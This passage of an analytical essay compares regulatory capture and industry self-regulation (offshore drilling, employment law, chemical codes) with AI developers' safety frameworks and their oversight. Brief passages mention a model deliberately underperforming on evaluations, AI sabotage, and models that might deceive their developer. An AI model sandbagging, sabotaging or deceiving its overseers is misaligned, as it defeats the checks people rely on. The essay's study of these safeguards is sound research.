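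It is also unclear how much of the delay API caused, since MMS could have refused to wait. In its 1994 Federal Register notice, MMS reported that many commenters had urged it to defer to API, but also that most of the companies it had invited to describe their safety programmes were encouraged by its initiative. So MMS had some industry support and still chose to hold back. It may have done so partly because it was weak. When MMS asked in 2006 who should verify companies' plans, most commenters opposed having it approve them and suggested a third party, because MMS might lack the staff and expertise. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume, Christopher Carrigan reinterprets the agency's behaviour, and the editors count the chapter among those suggesting that people diagnose capture too often.

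Corrosive capture is still the most natural reading of the dispute over this rule, because API asked for the delay, MMS granted it, and the first resulting standard had a serious gap. But this reading depends on inferring motive and guessing what MMS would have done otherwise. It also doesn't apply to all of API's nearly 700 standards, many of which cover matters such as drill pipe threads, where companies have strong reasons to want a good standard.

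API's position grew stronger after the accident. The commission had wanted the industry's new safety body to be independent of API, but in March 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, and it approves the center's board members. In 2013 the new federal regulator gave the center a formal role in the audit system for companies' safety programmes. Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that API gained influence as a supervisor as well as a rule-maker. However, the regulator went beyond API's text in 2013, adding four elements that Recommended Practice 75 had lacked, including workers' authority to stop unsafe work.

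### What experts say about AI policy

Researchers have only recently begun to look for capture in AI policy. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks in the United States, Britain and the EU. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

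| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status: deference to executives and technical experts | 7 |
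| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the most relevant to industry-written frameworks. One think-tank executive worried that companies' voluntary policies essentially set the agenda for regulation. A legislator who starts from a finished company policy may ask only how to improve it, not whether a different approach would be better. Wagner's information overload came up in only one interview. The experts thought AI companies gained more from withholding information than from supplying too much of it.

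Only a few experts mentioned standards bodies. Companies can afford to send more people to committees than civil society groups can. One interviewee suggested that some companies could be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies.

Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One thought AI companies were not yet seeking such protection because they had not successfully commercialised their products, which is no longer true. Another said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model already cost a billion dollars.

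These figures count interviews and do not measure influence. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers' list may have prompted people to mention channels they would not otherwise have thought of. Experts outside the companies can also see lobbying dinners and published policies more easily than a company's reasons. The interviews took place before most AI rules took effect, so they provide little evidence about enforcement.

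The experts' answers also show how hard the test would be to apply. Asked what AI regulation should achieve, they gave 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in even half of the interviews. Without an agreed account of the public interest, people can disagree about whether the same policy is capture or a sensible compromise. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against citing their study as evidence that it had.

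### Counting capture in news reports and public comments

Birhane, Angius and colleagues call capture an emergency in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles about AI regulation. They picked 25 of the articles from a collection they had shared among themselves and took the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the choice of articles strongly affected the results.

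The categories are also much broader than Carpenter and Moss would allow. They include breaking existing laws, exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining of unfair treatment. A company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily changed the law or how officials apply it. The list also includes consortia that set standards without other stakeholders, which is a reasonable warning sign but doesn't show whether the standard is any good.

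Two people annotated each article independently, and they often disagreed. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics to watch for and the arguments that accompany them. The most common argument is that regulation stifles innovation.

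Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested information capture more directly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. We would expect the opposite if companies were flooding agencies with technical material. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

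This is the best evidence so far against a simple version of Wagner's theory, but it leaves several possibilities open. Wagner was concerned with volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes some of the differences in volume. The researchers also excluded reports attached to the comments, where a company might put its bulkiest material. If companies mainly gain by withholding information, as experts in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews suggested, their comments would contain little evidence, which is what Tran and colleagues found. The files also don't record private meetings.

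An agency may also discuss a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to protect themselves in court, so frequent mentions of a company in a rule are poor evidence that the company shaped it.

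### When firms ask for strict rules

Scholars of capture have long complained about the quality of the evidence. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes Carpenter and Moss's finding that most people who allege capture make no rigorous effort to show causation. The accusation can also serve private interests. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that warn of capture when they would benefit from having no rules. They cite a study of Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire trade.

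A company that asks for strict rules may have good reasons. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that some AI companies really believed in putting public health and safety first. A careful firm may also want a rule because it already pays for precautions that its competitors skip. Another interviewee said that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Either motive would lead a company to ask for strict rules, and the same company may have both.

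*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even useful safety rules can favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, and a big company can bear the expense far more easily than a small one. Few people would want drug companies to stop testing, but the harm to small firms is a reason to look for a cheaper test that is as good. A large company's reaction to that cheaper test would be some evidence of its motives.

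Technology companies may not want barriers to competitors at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, says that in recent decades the industry has seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It adds that large firms have often exploited existing regulations, and that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens might also try to sway a regulator. Companies may still try to weaken safety rules, which worried Wei and colleagues' experts more than barriers did.

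Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard of proof will miss some real cases. They accept this because they think false accusations are more common than missed cases, which is reasonable for a scholar judging the past. But for a regulator deciding whether to rely on an industry's guide, proof of intent may come too late, after the guide has shaped inspections for 20 years. The regulator can ask for the drafts, check who paid the writers and commission its own review of the weakest requirements without accusing anyone.

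Comparing a company's public and private statements also helps. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Lobbying records or leaked drafts that show such a difference are better evidence of intent than the company's public statements or its profits.

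## When paperwork comes to count as compliance

Firms can also weaken a law without lobbying. When a law is vague, they have to decide for themselves how to comply. Judges and regulators may later accept the most common approach as compliance, whether or not it achieves the law's purpose. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes partly from inside the organisations it is meant to control.

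Edelman developed the theory from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it, and neither that act nor the related statutes told employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Employers could not tell from the text what would satisfy a court, so they took steps that would at least show they were paying attention. They appointed equal-opportunity officers, wrote anti-discrimination policies and created grievance procedures. They also made ordinary personnel decisions more formal, for example by requiring a series of warnings before a dismissal. Over the next few decades these arrangements spread among employers until people regarded them as normal good practice.

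As Krieger, Best and Edelman explain in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), employment lawyers then assured their clients that such procedures could protect them from liability, and lawyers defending employers made the same argument to judges. Most federal judges had led organisations or represented large ones before their appointment, so the argument sounded reasonable to them. Eventually judges began to treat the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated.

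But a procedure can exist without having any effect. An employer can appoint an equal-opportunity officer and give that officer no power to overrule managers. Research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that diversity training and networking programmes, which are among the most common measures, did little for women and minorities. Agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring and promotion did increase their numbers in management.

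Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in the new grievance procedure, or may just want to be safe, as drug makers did when they validated systems they saw no need to validate. The lawyer who recommends the procedure is giving sound advice, since courts do accept it. A judge with too many cases may use it as a shortcut. Some employers do exploit the process, for instance by using a disciplinary policy to cover up a discriminatory dismissal.

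Capture does depend on intent, at least under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Someone investigating capture would search lobbying records and early drafts, and might find nothing wrong. The remedy is also different, because keeping lobbyists away from officials will not help much if the officials assume that a written procedure works.

### How judges treated employers' policies

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When organizations rule* by analysing 1,024 opinions from federal employment discrimination cases between 1965 and 1999. They drew the sample by sorting about 51,000 decisions from a legal database by date and taking every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training coded how the judges treated 45 types of policy, office and procedure. For each type, they recorded whether the judge mentioned it, whether the judge thought it relevant to the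 question of discrimination, and whether the judge deferred to it. Deference meant using it as evidence for the employer without seriously examining whether it worked.

Some judges never asked whether a procedure was effective. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination partly because the employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him that using it would be "useless". The court also accepted that he had lost his job in a general reduction in staff, although he was the only person dismissed.

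Other courts saw defects in a company's policy and deferred to it anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman accused her supervisor of harassment. The company's policy required her to complain first to that supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both problems but still ruled for the company, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges could examine a company's policy rather than accept it at face value. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court ruled for her, finding that her promotion would not have broken the rule and that in many cases the company had not applied it to men whose wives worked there.

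Edelman and colleagues found that deference increased over the 35 years. It was most likely when the employee had little clout, and when the judge had to decide something that nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motive. Krieger and colleagues report that, in the same sample, judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion on average and examined 0.42, finding nearly half of those they examined inadequate. Judges may have looked hardest at the structures that seemed suspicious, so we can't assume that half of the ones they deferred to were also inadequate, but some probably were.

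Krieger and colleagues also found that employers were much more likely to win outright when the judge deferred. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Deference may not have caused the victories, because a judge who has already decided that an employee's case is weak may mention the employer's policy only to support that decision. The researchers controlled for the type of claim, the stage of the case and the judge's politics, but had no direct measure of the strength of each employee's evidence.

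Another limit is that the coders recorded whether a judge examined a procedure, not whether the judge was right about it, so some of the procedures that judges accepted without question may have worked well. A judge may also defer because a higher court has said that a procedure matters, as the Supreme Court did for harassment cases in 1998. But judges deferred even more often in cases about an employer's motive, where precedent gave them less reason to, which supports Edelman's explanation.

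Privacy law may be going the same way. Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) argues that people are mistaking weak training courses, audits and paper trails for actual adherence to the law. It draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives of companies that sell compliance products. In Axios' summary of the argument, *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), companies can avoid large and painful changes because the legal system leaves much of the enforcement to them. Waldman does not think bad motives are enough to explain this, and warns in *Industry Unbound* that stories of good versus evil are less common in reality than in fiction.

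Interviews are a good way to learn how a company's staff understand the law, but they can't measure how much privacy customers lose as a result. Applying the theory also requires a way to tell which procedures are empty. A grievance procedure that protects people who complain is better than none, and a company with a thick compliance file may also be careful. Telling the difference requires measuring conduct separately from the paperwork.

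### The chemical industry's code

Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports from individual plants on the toxic chemicals they release. In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a code of conduct called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

The association was worried about the industry's reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash studied the environmental codes of several trade associations and found that they appeared only in industries the public thought unsafe or untrustworthy.

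Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how much a company had to achieve. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could satisfy its call for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

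King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but the gap was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms or plants that their other data did not capture. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could report impressive progress even if the code had contributed nothing to it.

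The code may have reduced pollution mostly at companies that had not signed it, an effect this comparison would not show. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to them.

A more serious problem is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to reduce were also the keenest to join, members would look bad even if the programme had helped them. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins on behalf of all its plants, so the study could use the circumstances of a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local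 pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the programme more attractive to the company, but would not directly reduce emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so a plant whose owner joined would have lost nearly four years of progress. The exact figure is doubtful, because in the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, the researchers found no reduction in pollution per employee on average, and increases of 7% to 9% in some of their models. King and Lenox had suggested a reason why a pollution code could make a plant dirtier. If membership protects a company from public pressure, the company can make less effort.

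### Fewer accidents

The same two economists got a more encouraging result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69.3%.

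The raw figures show the opposite. The slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* report 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. The estimated benefit comes from a model of what would have happened to members without the programme. The model relies on the fact that some companies already had to cut certain hazardous air pollutants by law, which made joining cheaper. This works only if having more of those pollutants does not itself affect a plant's risk of accidents. The researchers argue that equipment for cleaning exhaust air has little to do with preventing falls or explosions, which is plausible but hard to prove.

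The size of the effect is also hard to believe. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and the researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents. They estimated that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, but 6.70 of the accidents most closely related to the code. The second figure cannot be larger than the first, because it counts only some of the same accidents, so the estimates must be imprecise. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents, or roughly 30%. That is more believable, though matching cannot correct for differences missing from the data.

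Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think cost explains why the code could have prevented accidents even though it didn't reduce pollution. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, and a company with fewer accidents can save on insurance and legal claims. At the association's quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading firms put pressure on those whose companies were not complying. To reduce pollution, a company usually has to buy new equipment or redesign its process. The law did not regulate some of the chemicals in the data, so reducing them would not necessarily have saved the company money.

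This fits Coglianese and Lazer's point that a regulator has little to enforce where good planning pays for itself. A voluntary code can prompt managers to do what is already in the company's interest, but the evidence from Responsible Care suggests that it is much less likely to make them do something expensive for the public's benefit.

### Bringing in outside auditors

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to King and Lenox that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. That year the association also announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that certification began in 2005, and that all members had to complete their first audits by the end of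 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. The auditors visited both headquarters and plants.

Two teams tested the change by comparing members before and after 2005 with non-members over the same period. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

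These results do not rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are so rare that a modest improvement is hard to detect. But they are disappointing, because the lack of outside checks had been one of the main criticisms of the programme. The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a plant could pass while its pollution stayed the same. The code also had less to add by then, because the share of Responsible Care activities covered by law had risen from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002.

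Certification of this kind has apparently worked elsewhere. The association modelled its audits on those for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues describe two studies, which they consider the most systematic, that found plants with ISO 14001 certificates cut pollution more than plants without them. But the certified plants had chosen to be audited, and companies that volunteer may already be planning to improve. Members of the American Chemistry Council, by contrast, had to accept the auditors or leave.

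King is more positive about how the programme turned out. In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report as saying that the research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have led the association to change its rules, but the two later studies give little reason to think that the new rules changed what happened at the plants.

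### How to recognise a paper code

A working code is more likely to name a measurable result, such as tonnes of a chemical released or the number of women promoted. A count of completed training courses or signed self-assessments shows outsiders only that the company has done the paperwork. Even a good measure needs a comparison. Chemical companies' emissions fell sharply in the 1990s, and it took figures for non-members to show that the code was probably not the reason.

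Violations should also carry a penalty that the company would notice. Trade associations are badly placed to impose one, because they depend on their members and antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other. King and Lenox conclude that the penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or a campaign group with access to the data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the nuclear industry's reviewers at INPO. If a code has been in force for ten years and nobody has ever lost membership, a certificate or a contract over it, either every member has behaved well or nobody is enforcing it. Outsiders cannot tell which unless they can see the members' results.

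The value of an outside check depends on what the checker is allowed to examine. An auditor can confirm that a grievance procedure exists without learning whether employees dare to use it. The judge in the *McDowell* case compared the company's rule with its actual decisions, and an auditor can do the same by checking a random sample of past decisions against the code. It helps if someone other than the company chooses the sample.

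The most persuasive evidence that a code restrains a company is a decision the company would have made differently without it. The company might have delayed a product, shut down a process or reinstated an employee because its own rules required it, even though this cost money. Anyone who scores AI developers' safety frameworks from the published text alone will miss this evidence. A company can publicise one flattering example, so an outsider should also ask whether managers who wanted an exception always got one, which would mean the code is not restraining them.

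## What AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A month later, ahead of a British summit on AI safety, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing its own framework, the Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

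A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish frameworks too. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework.

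The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, publishes technical reports on what the frameworks have in common and how to implement them. These reports are the AI industry's closest equivalent to GAMP, because they describe shared practice and are not binding. Each framework is a single company's policy, but OpenAI now also wants to build voluntary standards with the other leading developers.

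### The parts of a framework

A framework's central promise is that if a model has a particular dangerous capability, the developer will have particular protections in place before going further with it. To put this promise into practice, a framework needs a capability threshold, an evaluation, a set of safeguards, a decision-maker and a procedure for amending the text.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns entirely new weapons, which only a few hundred leading specialists could now help design. The third covers AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage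 its work with disastrous results, and the fourth covers AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up.

The developer needs an evaluation to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For the first threshold, testers might measure how much a model helps a novice plan the steps of making a pathogen. Anthropic does not name the tests in its policy because, it says, it cannot yet specify in detail which ones will show whether a model has reached a threshold. An evaluation can also miss a danger, for instance if the model deliberately performs badly.

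The safeguards for the first threshold include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Its security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without any filters.

Stelling and colleagues want developers to make both halves of the promise measurable by stating which test result counts as dangerous and how strong the protection must then be. Developers would also leave a margin for error and commit to pausing if they could not reach that level of protection. An outsider could check such a promise much more easily than the one Anthropic currently recommends for the industry, which is that a developer should make "a strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.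 Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

### Who decides and who checks

Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a risk report on the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the report is good enough and what the company will train or release as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if it relies heavily on the argument that the models' marginal risk is low, meaning that they add little to the danger other developers already create.

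OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework set out a similar arrangement. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. At both companies, executives who are also responsible for revenue make the first decision. The US Navy's submarine safety programme avoids that by giving a separate authority control over designs.

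Most other developers have put less in writing. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. They gave Anthropic 75% and three other companies 25% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a developer can keep its commitment by considering a pause, even if it decides against one.

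Anthropic has gone further than most developers in arranging outside checks. Its policy requires external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer, who can have no financial interest in the company. The reviewer sees almost all of the report and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy.

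About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The company says this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could establish that the required executives approved a report on time, but not that they were right to approve it. The auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much the same job, and two studies found no significant effect on emissions or accidents.

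In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, also reviews the sabotage assessment. The assessment concerns whether models like Claude could be deceiving the company, so Claude's approval is weak evidence on that question, though it may well catch errors that people miss.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. No one outside the company has to agree. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, which is faster than official standards bodies can revise their standards.

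Readers can follow the revisions in the change log. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without such a log, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening of the commitment.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason in the change log |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Moved full assessments from every three months to every six, or to a fourfold rise in effective computing power | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
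| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its current security standard must stop | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk |
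| February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy | Explained separately |
| April 2026 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None |
| July 2026 | Narrowed the automated-research threshold | The old wording could count a steady pace of progress as acceleration |
| July 2026 | Limited the full risk report to 200 or more employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely |
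| July 2026 | Required itself to disclose every redaction in a public report | Its previous report already did so |

Anthropic had a plausible reason for nearly all of these changes, and some of them tightened the policy. But the company itself decided when to loosen it, in several cases because a commitment had proved difficult or inconvenient to keep, whereas a drug maker that finds a validation requirement inconvenient still has to satisfy an inspector.

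The February rewrite made the biggest changes. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

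Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is reasonable for a company whose rivals really are more reckless, but any developer can say the same about its rivals. If five companies each refuse to stop first, all five continue, even if each would prefer a general halt. Anthropic accepts that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough.

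GovAI, a British research organisation, gives the rewrite qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It values the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. It also thinks honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. It worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding risk reports.

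Anthropic replaced the old promise partly with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it sets for itself and describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It says it will grade its own progress on them. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system's findings with those of outsiders over about five months. Public deadlines may help safety staff get time and money from the rest of the company. But Anthropic had expected to succeed and already had a technical approach in mind, so the goal may not have changed its plans much.

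### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic also wrote down what it would do in three situations involving competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
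- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

If two competitors were each about a month behind Anthropic, one with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones, neither clause would apply. The first would not apply because Anthropic would lack a clear lead, and the second would not because one competitor would be unsafe. Anthropic would then have no specific duty to delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is when a binding promise would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its executives.

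The third clause, like Learned Hand's reasoning in the tugboat case, lets the most careful company raise the standard for the rest. But Hand also held that a whole industry's neglect of a precaution did not excuse a firm for neglecting it too, and clauses about rivals can give companies that excuse.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote two months earlier that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Both companies reason that one developer's restraint does little good if another developer's system poses the same danger. Stelling and colleagues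 counter that standards can weaken collectively over time when several companies measure risk against one another. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment should at least make such a decline visible.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the new Californian and European requirements. In it, OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the laws' thresholds for computing power. Anthropic likewise says that it will meet any requirements outside its policy through other documents. This division lets a company experiment with its voluntary policy, but it also means that regulators may be unable to enforce its best-known promises.

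### Scoring the texts

Stelling and colleagues, who all worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The companies could reasonably blame these low scores on AI risk management being only a few years old, so the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best answer any of the twelve gave on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best combination would score 75%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any new science, so they have less excuse for a low score there.

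The frameworks scored lowest on points that would limit what a company could do later. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. For the risk that people lose control of an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than protections they would use.

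The criteria come from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's own view of good practice. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that a company may not follow its framework. Legal endogeneity would also be a danger if investors or regulators began to rely on such scores, because a company could gain points by appointing a risk officer with no power. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so the top-scoring text is no longer in force.

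### What companies did about their White House promises

A company's conduct can be better or worse than its written commitments suggest. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of what sixteen companies had done to meet eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Seven of the companies made the commitments in July 2023 and the rest over the following year. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

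The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The researchers counted only what companies disclosed, so the eleven companies in that last figure may still have protected their models. A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, and it would then score the same as a company with no security. Some signatories mostly do not develop models. The scores can also be too generous, since an indicator such as "Advance AI safety research" is easy to satisfy, and a company gets the point even if it would have done the research anyway.

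Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The White House wrote vague commitments, applied the same ones to very different companies, and created no way to monitor them. The researchers suggest that companies should have had to report after six months on what they had done and whether the commitments had changed what they did. Responsible Care had the same weakness in its early years.

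### OpenAI stops a training run and a release

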